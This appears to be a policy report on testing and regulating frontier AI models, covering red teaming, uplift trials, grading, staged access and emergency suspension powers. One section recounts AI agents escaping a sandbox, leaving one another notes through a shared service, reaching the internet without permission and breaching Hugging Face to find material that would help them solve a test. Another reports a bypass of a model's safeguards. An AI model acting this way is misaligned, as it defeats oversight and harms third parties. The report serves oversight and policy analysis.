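According to the system card (a safety report) that Anthropic published in September 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an automated virology test on which human experts averaged about 0.22. This is good evidence that the model can answer hard questions about viruses, but not that a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. Testers need people to find that out: experts to attack the model, graders to judge its answers, or participants in a controlled trial of what people achieve with its help.

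### Experts who attack the model

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. Each tester gets a goal, such as getting the model to help with an attack, tries many ways of reaching it and records what works. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts exercises by size into those with fewer than 100 people, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. Paid crowdworkers can staff a large exercise, but testing for weapons knowledge requires specialists, who are scarce.

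Anthropic gave specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence an early version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards. Each expert developed a catastrophic scenario with the model, then rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert). They also rated the plan's feasibility from 0 to 3. The biologists' median score for help was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

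The experts also noticed faults that a test of final answers would probably miss. The model's first plans were too optimistic, and its answers played down practical obstacles until someone challenged them. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some yields and doses were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The same model may therefore be much more useful to a trained attacker than to a beginner, and a single score can't show that difference.

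Anthropic also ran a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in language models, designed a defence for crops against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise couldn't test this opinion because every team had the model.

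Red teaming that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because another expert might have succeeded. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological tests, points out that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that researchers haven't agreed on what an exercise should cover, and that most testing is in English.

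Some developers also collect reports from early customers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 such partners alongside targeted red teaming. Customers will notice faults that appear in ordinary work, but they aren't trying to cause harm.

### People who grade the answers

A grader reads a model's answer and scores it against written criteria, ideally without knowing which model produced it. Graders are most useful when no program can recognise a good answer. Anthropic, for example, used software to score a test in which models designed DNA fragments. The company concluded that the software might reject valid approaches and pass designs that would never work, and plans to retire the test. A specialist reading the designs would be more likely to catch both mistakes.

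Human evaluations have no usual number of graders or hours. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed people who build and use red-teaming datasets. Most trusted human judgement more than automated scoring, and eight used human judgement in some form, but they had no common standards for choosing graders or designing the grading.

Graders often disagree, and averaging their scores can hide this. Two of Anthropic's three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a score of 3), while the third found it a very weak assistant (a 0). The average is 2, which none of them gave. A regulator should ask the chemists to score one another's transcripts. If they still disagree, the criteria are too vague, but if they agree, the model probably gave them different amounts of help, perhaps because they asked different questions.

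A high rate of agreement between graders can also mislead. Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 answers, each fails 100, and they agree on 900. The 100 disagreements mean that they failed only 50 answers in common, so half of the answers that one grader failed would have passed with the other. When failures are rare, a regulator should ask how often graders agree about the failures.

### Participants in controlled trials

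In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare the results. Many researchers call the difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

Developers' own trials have been small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven developers, had reported one. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Groups this small can reveal only very large effects.

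#### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a much larger trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

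The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a substitute. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models reducing the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

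They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered beforehand. But other results also point to modest help. A larger share of the people with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without them.

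Automated tests could not have shown how people used the models. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

A regulator can conclude that models from mid-2025 probably didn't multiply beginners' success on such tasks by more than about 2.6, and that high scores on written tests overstated the models' practical help. The trial can't show that the models gave no help. If the legal limit were a doubling of success, the trial couldn't establish whether the models exceeded it, because 2 lies well inside the interval. A trial would need at least 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from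 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues' trial is even weaker evidence about current models. By June 2026, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a different group from beginners. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial on virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. This is a large difference, but producing a virus takes much more than a good protocol, as Hong and colleagues' participants found. Their trial is a useful baseline and its design is worth repeating, but it would be a mistake to use it to conclude that a model released a year later is safe.

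*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because regulators don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer and would learn more from a detailed description of how people work with a model. That is sensible while the aim is to understand the risk. But once a law makes a model's release depend on the result, someone has to judge whether a difference was due to chance, which a description can't show.

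#### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether a model could influence people, whereas participants in the biology trial used the model themselves. The result was much clearer than the biology trial's. The team, mostly from Oxford and AISI, released the paper in June and later added a follow-up survey. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something neutral.

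In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and the members of the public £12. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

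When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted AI had probably won by supplying more factual claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. Only a trial with people can show whether such claims change anyone's mind, although software can count and check them.

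The follow-up makes the result less alarming. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would produce a lasting change.

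The persuasion trial was more precise largely because of what it measured. Each conversation produced a score on a fine scale within minutes, whereas eight weeks in the biology trial's laboratory produced a single yes or no on the main outcome, which was nearly always no. At 14 minutes each, the conversations took about 4,400 hours in total, a fifth of the roughly 22,600 hours participants spent in the biology trial. A regulator commissioning a trial should therefore choose an outcome that many participants can at least partly achieve.

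### China's tests of a model's answers

China's State Administration for Market Regulation includes human grading in its standard for generative AI services, which also contains the training-data checks described earlier. The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 types of risk. These are the 29 that apply to training data, plus seriously inaccurate answers and useless ones in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. An appendix sets out reference methods for the tests.

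| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Software checks answers | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The software check uses keywords and classifiers. The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates, while the question banks need monthly updates. Keyword matching is fast and consistent but misses harmful answers that don't contain the listed words. A classifier can catch some of those, and human graders can consider the context. The model has to pass both the human and the software check, so if it passes one because of a weakness in that check, it can still fail the other.

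The limit on refusals is a good idea for other countries to copy. A model that refused everything would do very well on most safety tests despite being useless. It would fail the Chinese test, which also requires models to answer legitimate questions about subjects like history, health, gender and the country's political system.

The 90% mark has the same weakness as the pass rates for training data. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. A model could answer all 50 questions on one risk unacceptably and still score 97.5% on a bank of 2,000 if its other answers were acceptable. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would fix this.

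### Comparing automated and human testing

Automated tests are usually much faster than human testing. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports an automated red-teaming exercise that took about three hours, and says a full assessment takes days rather than weeks. These figures come from the system's developers, who didn't formally compare its choice of attacks with an expert's. They also concede that no fixed catalogue of attacks can be complete.

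| | Automated evaluation | Expert red team | Controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per attempt, though good tests are expensive to build | High per hour | Very high if it needs a laboratory |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Repeatability | High | Low, because it depends on the experts | Fair, with the same design and enough people |
| Coverage | Thousands of cases, mostly of planned kinds | Few cases, but some that nobody had planned | One or two questions |
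| Realism | Often low | Good for skilled attackers | Good for ordinary users, within safe limits |

#### What $250,000 would buy

Suppose a regulator has $250,000 to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 gives a price of $50 per million tokens for a related Anthropic model and estimates that specialists in machine learning and biology earn $150 to $250 an hour, of which this example uses $200. The other quantities are assumptions, and the total excludes the cost of the regulator's own staff.

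| Test | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short questions | 2,000 tokens each | $1,000 |
| 1,000 long automated tasks | 1 million tokens each | $50,000 |
| Expert red team | 10 experts for 40 hours | $80,000 |
| Two specialists grade 300 answers | 10 minutes per answer each | $20,000 |
| Written trial with 60 people | 16 hours each at $50, plus two graders for 2 hours per plan | $96,000 |
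| Total | | $247,000 |

The regulator should run the automated tests first. If the model does badly even with good tools and a generous token limit, the regulator can stop there and save $196,000.

A budget of $250,000 is too small for a laboratory trial. At $25 an hour, each participant in a trial as long as Hong and colleagues' would cost $3,900, so the budget would cover 64 people and leave nothing for the laboratory. Several governments could instead share the cost of a large trial every year or two and use it to check whether the cheaper tests predict what people can actually do.

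#### When each kind of test should decide

Automated results should decide a case when a program can verify the outcome and there are enough trials to measure it. They suit testing whether an updated model leaves its permitted scope more often than its predecessor, and testing hacking, where a program can confirm that an attack worked.

A red team should be able to block a release by demonstrating a serious failure that other testers can reproduce, but failing to find one shouldn't be enough to clear a model. Controlled trials take too long for most release decisions, but they should count most in decisions about long-lasting rules, such as whether to relax a burdensome restriction on biology questions.

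Human and automated tests may also lead to different conclusions. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Partly because of these scores, the company accepted that the model might give significant help with known weapons. But it relied mainly on its human testers to conclude that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for new ones. The outside reviewers agreed with that conclusion but thought it depended too heavily on a few people's opinions.

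A law should specify in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. For irreversible harms, the safer default is to keep strong safeguards until better tests show they are unnecessary. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), trials, red teaming and automated tests couldn't rule out significant help with weapons, so Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards.

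### Hazards of testing in dangerous fields

Expert testing can create the danger it is meant to detect. A successful red team may produce a workable plan for a weapon, along with a record of the questions that led to it. The team also needs a version of the model without safeguards, which would be valuable to a thief. Even a trial with harmless materials teaches its participants laboratory skills.

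Testers can reduce these risks by substituting less dangerous materials or tasks. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. They also split the process into separate tasks and asked security and virology experts to review the paper before publication. Anthropic's crop exercise tested similar planning skills on a defensive problem. Each substitution makes the test safer but less realistic, so a regulator has to judge how far success at the substitute indicates a real danger.

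Secrecy also makes results harder to check. AISI doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, because many contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. The researchers instead published 24 examples and the measurements behind their results. For biological tests, a regulator could let a few vetted outsiders read the full records on secure premises. Testers may also need support, since *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that the work can be hard on them.

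### Evaluators whom the developer pays

Most expert testing happens at the developer's invitation, and the developer usually also pays the experts, controls their access and decides what to publish. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften a bad result, and the developer can stop inviting evaluators who report bad results in full. Human testing is more exposed to this pressure than automated testing because it depends on evaluators' opinions, which nobody can check by rerunning a test.

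Developers' public commitments to outside testing often leave out useful details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for its policy on open-ended testing by outsiders. The developer had praised its network of experts but had not committed to a process for finding new risks or explained its methods. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers, such as autonomy.

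Industry-funded research can still have value. Hong and colleagues' trial was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity charity. Both had representatives on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the researchers registered their main outcome before the work began, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the funders had no authority over the design. Readers can check most of these precautions, so they are more useful than a general assurance of independence.

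According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, review developers regularly and report within 72 hours any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. Registration would help exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer that could choose among registered firms might still pick the most lenient. It would be better for developers to pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which would assign the evaluator. The evaluator should also be free to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. METR did not have that freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

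The regulator could check for leniency by occasionally sending a second team, chosen without the developer's involvement, to test the same model. If the developer's usual evaluators repeatedly rated models as safer than the second team did, the regulator should stop relying on those evaluators.

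## Regulating release and use

An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to decide what its developer and customers may do with it. Rules on release cover who may have a model, in what form and with what safeguards. For example, a law could let only vetted security firms have a model that is good at hacking. Rules on use cover what a system may decide or do once somebody has it. A law could require lenders to offer rejected applicants a human review, whether the lender bought, built or downloaded the model.

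### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It attaches duties to a longer list of high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery also counts as high-risk.

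Within each area the Act lists particular tasks. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, for example, while detecting financial fraud is not. A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only sorts incoming documents or prepares material for a person to assess. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

The Act divides duties between the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it. The supplier must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The user must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system and monitor how it performs.

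Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Until the duties begin, a rejected borrower in Europe has to rely on data protection and discrimination law. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so systems released during the delay, which is 16 months for the listed uses, may be exempt too.

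### A job advertisement under Texas HB 1709

The Texas bill HB 1709, filed in December 2024, used a much more general definition. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affects a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, things such as jobs, housing, credit and health care.

Suppose a restaurant chain pays a social media company to run a job advertisement for cooks. The platform's ranking system chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The system has arguably affected their access to a job before the chain has made a decision about any applicant, and it was the main factor in choosing who saw the advertisement. On that reading, the chain has deployed a high-risk system and must assess its impact, though it can't find out how the platform picks the audience.

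The EU's list includes targeted job advertisements by name, with good reason. A ranking system that shows engineering jobs mainly to men harms the women who miss the advertisement, and they don't know they have anything to complain about. The Texas wording was faulty because it covered the advertisement by accident and could have placed duties on a business that was unable to carry them out. A better clause would name targeted job advertisements and require the platform to test for bias, since the platform has the records.

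Legislators can catch such accidents by listing 50 ordinary business uses of software and checking which ones a definition covers. A definition that covers a recruiter's spelling checker is too broad.

Texas instead passed a much narrower law, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It mainly prohibits using AI for harmful purposes, such as intentional unlawful discrimination, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. The restaurant chain is safe under this law, as is a lender whose model has inherited an unintended bias, which is probably a more common problem than deliberate discrimination.

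### The case for and against rules on use

Use rules do better on closeness to the harm than on any of the other five questions for comparing targets. A lending regulator can examine actual loan decisions regardless of how many operations it took to train the model. The rules also leave research free, because a university can train any model as long as nobody uses it for a listed purpose. They go out of date slowly, since refusing someone a loan will still be the same act even after methods of scoring borrowers have changed many times. Existing agencies already understand lending, medicine and employment, so a government doesn't have to build all of its expertise from scratch.

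The main objection is that the organisation using a model often can't detect defects that arose in training. A hospital that buys a model has no way to find 250 planted documents in its pre-training data, and ordinary tests may not trigger the backdoor they created. Even a simple bias can be too small for one user to notice. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 55% from an equally qualified second group. For a lender with 100 applicants from each, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone typically moves it) is about 7 percentage points, so the lender couldn't tell the bias from chance. A developer with the results of 1,000 such lenders would have 100,000 applicants in each group and a standard error of about 0.2 points, which would make the bias obvious.

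A use rule should therefore require users to report outcomes to the developer, with suitable privacy protection, and require the developer to look for patterns in them. The EU's division of duties partly does this, but the developer of a general-purpose model may be two or three companies away from the lender.

Rules on use are also easy to satisfy in name only. A lender can say that the model only advises and that an employee makes the decision. If the employee agrees with the model in 9,990 of 10,000 cases and spends ten seconds on each, the model is making the decision. Regulators should ask how often employees disagree with the model and how long they spend on each case, since low figures for either are hard to reconcile with the lender's claim.

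The biggest gap in rules on use is harm that involves no compliant user. Someone building a biological weapon won't obey a rule against it, so the law has to control who gets the model. An agent that acts outside its permitted scope may do damage before the developer has any customers.

### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer gives a powerful model to a few people first and widens access as evidence about its safety accumulates. The developer can also give different groups different versions.

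Anthropic sold the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in this way, with stronger safeguards on Fable. It first did so on 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these two share one underlying model, but only a few trusted partners received Mythos 5, which they use to defend computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release of a model of this class. The public version has since been updated to Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

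The public version depends heavily on classifiers that block requests and answers that look dangerous. When they block a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user who finds a minor way around the classifiers usually reaches only harmless material.

The margin causes more harmless requests to be blocked. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer widens the margin so that the classifier catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 5%, it will stop about one more dangerous request and 40,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about engineering a virus, but hardly for routine work on software faults.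 Percentages can also mislead, because an attacker who finds one reliable bypass can use it repeatedly.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra by function when it released the model in September 2026. Astra was the first model the company had classed as "Critical" for hacking ability. Ordinary customers could use Astra for programming, writing and research, but their version refused advanced hacking requests. OpenAI kept the full hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access under looser safeguards.

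This approach suits models that can hack, because defenders need the same skills as attackers and will be worse off if a developer withholds the model from everyone. It also limits the damage from a wrong decision, since the developer can widen or narrow access later. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and large American companies are easier to vet than a volunteer in another country who maintains widely used free software. Anyone who steals a trusted partner's login also gets access to the partner's version of the model.

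So far, governments have influenced staged access mostly by asking companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. With a written rule, companies would at least know what evidence they need before moving to the next stage.

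The rule would also have to define release carefully. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model if it gives the model to another party mainly for development or evaluation. Without this exception, sending a model to outside testers would trigger the duties of a release. But a company could call 10,000 early customers "evaluators" to avoid those duties. A limit on how many people may have access under the exception would prevent this.

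### Why published weights can't be recalled

Staged access depends on the developer keeping the weights on its own servers. Once it publishes them, it can't correct a fault in every copy or cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. Users can leave out a classifier that runs as a separate program. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are harder to remove, but users can often do so with further training.

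After an order to stop distribution, the main websites might delete the files, but copies would remain on people's own disks. That is why the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 was irreversible within days. Whoever decides to publish a model therefore has to allow for everything users may later learn to do with it, including with tools and methods that don't yet exist.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models. A law could also require developers to offer a highly capable model through their own servers for several months before publishing its weights. Outsiders would have time to find serious dangers while the developer could still withdraw the model. This would delay researchers who need the weights, but that is easier to repair than publishing weights that should have been withheld.

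Open weights have advantages for the public. Independent researchers can study the model in detail, small firms can adapt it cheaply, and nobody can take it away from them. The case for that permanence became more persuasive in June 2026, when customers lost access to two of Anthropic's models overnight. A regulator should also consider how much releasing a model's weights would add to what people already have, because blocking the release achieves little if an equally capable model is freely available.

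### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began inside OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first signs to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. Within a week, other agents were using the same service as a message board to leave one another notes. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the service, and at about the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

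OpenAI had further warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking part in a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the service crashed on 4 July, investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

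The agents were looking for material that would help them solve the test, and guessed that Hugging Face might host it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and credentials whose owners had exposed them online to break into parts of its production network, and downloaded four private code repositories. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

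Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

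A rule on release wouldn't have prevented any of this. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copy under test ran without the safeguards that apply to customers. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Capability tests require testers to switch safeguards off, so a model may be most dangerous before release, when release rules don't yet apply.

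### Which laws cover internal deployment and testing

California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use of their models in their safety frameworks, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. But the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach apparently caused neither. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute.

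The EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The prototype probably fell outside the Act for that reason, unless it counted as a version of a model already on sale. Purely internal use of an unreleased model may also fall outside the Act, as long as it isn't essential to providing a product to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Using a model only to help researchers build its successor could meet those conditions.

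The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally. Loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary of the bill, large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and breaches of the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. ARI would define deployment to include internal use. It would require developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days.

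Ordinary law offers a weaker remedy. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, but computer crime laws generally require intent, and the company's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face could presumably sue for negligence, but only after the damage had been done.

The rule on sealed environments, drafted in the section on training techniques, would have applied to these tests and required a report of any breach within three days. If OpenAI had recognised the events of 26 May as a breach, a regulator would have heard about them by 29 May, six weeks before the attack. Staff might not have recognised them, since people responding to later alerts missed the importance of the agents' messages. An internal rule should therefore define a breach in terms a junior engineer can apply at night. It could start by counting any unauthorised connection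 to the internet as a breach.

### Powers to stop a model

A regulator that learns of such a danger may need to stop a model at once, before anyone can investigate fully. The power to do this is valuable because a developer may be unwilling to shut down a profitable product. It is also easy to misuse, and a mistaken order can cut millions of people off from the model.

#### The June 2026 suspension

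The American government used export control law to restrict access to two Anthropic models, though it had no statute written for this purpose. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. The letter didn't order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

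The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that their method gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, but Anthropic says it exposed only some software flaws and code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic also says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with published weights. If Anthropic is right, the suspension did almost nothing to limit access to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, but the government has not published evidence that would settle it.

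The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A letter of 30 June said a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

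The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere. It also treated access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch, because users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights. The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability by distillation. But a determined engineer can also work out some of a finished program's source code, and export rules still don't treat releasing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had advised companies for years that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce the power it lacked.

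A customer with staff in Canada sued, and members of Congress questioned the department in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). The head of the responsible bureau later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### Five designs compared

The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but would have to make a written finding to issue a final order. A final order would last for 90 days, and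 renewing it would require a new finding.

Anthropic's draft bill uses the same two numbers but requires the government to convince a judge first. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. ARI proposes a middle course, in which an order takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

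The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Power | What the government must show | Who decides | How long it lasts | What it can stop |
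|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export letter | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce | No fixed end | Access by foreign persons, including staff |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Commerce, with later court review | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Development, release and internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people, from a listed cause | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not given in published summaries | Release or use |
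| ARI's plan | Present or imminent severe harm | A senior official, then a court | 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Development, internal use and release |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties or a serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | No fixed end | Availability on the EU market |

The evidence Anthropic described in June would probably not have met the standard in either American bill, since finding flaws that weaker models can also find is far from a billion-dollar attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, Commerce could have issued a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The company could have asked the department for a hearing, but until the order became final, courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. An order served on 12 June might have lasted until 27 July, more than twice as long as the actual suspension. The bill has better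 standards than the June letter but could still leave a mistaken order in place for weeks.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could try to avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which was the department's stated concern in June. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model.

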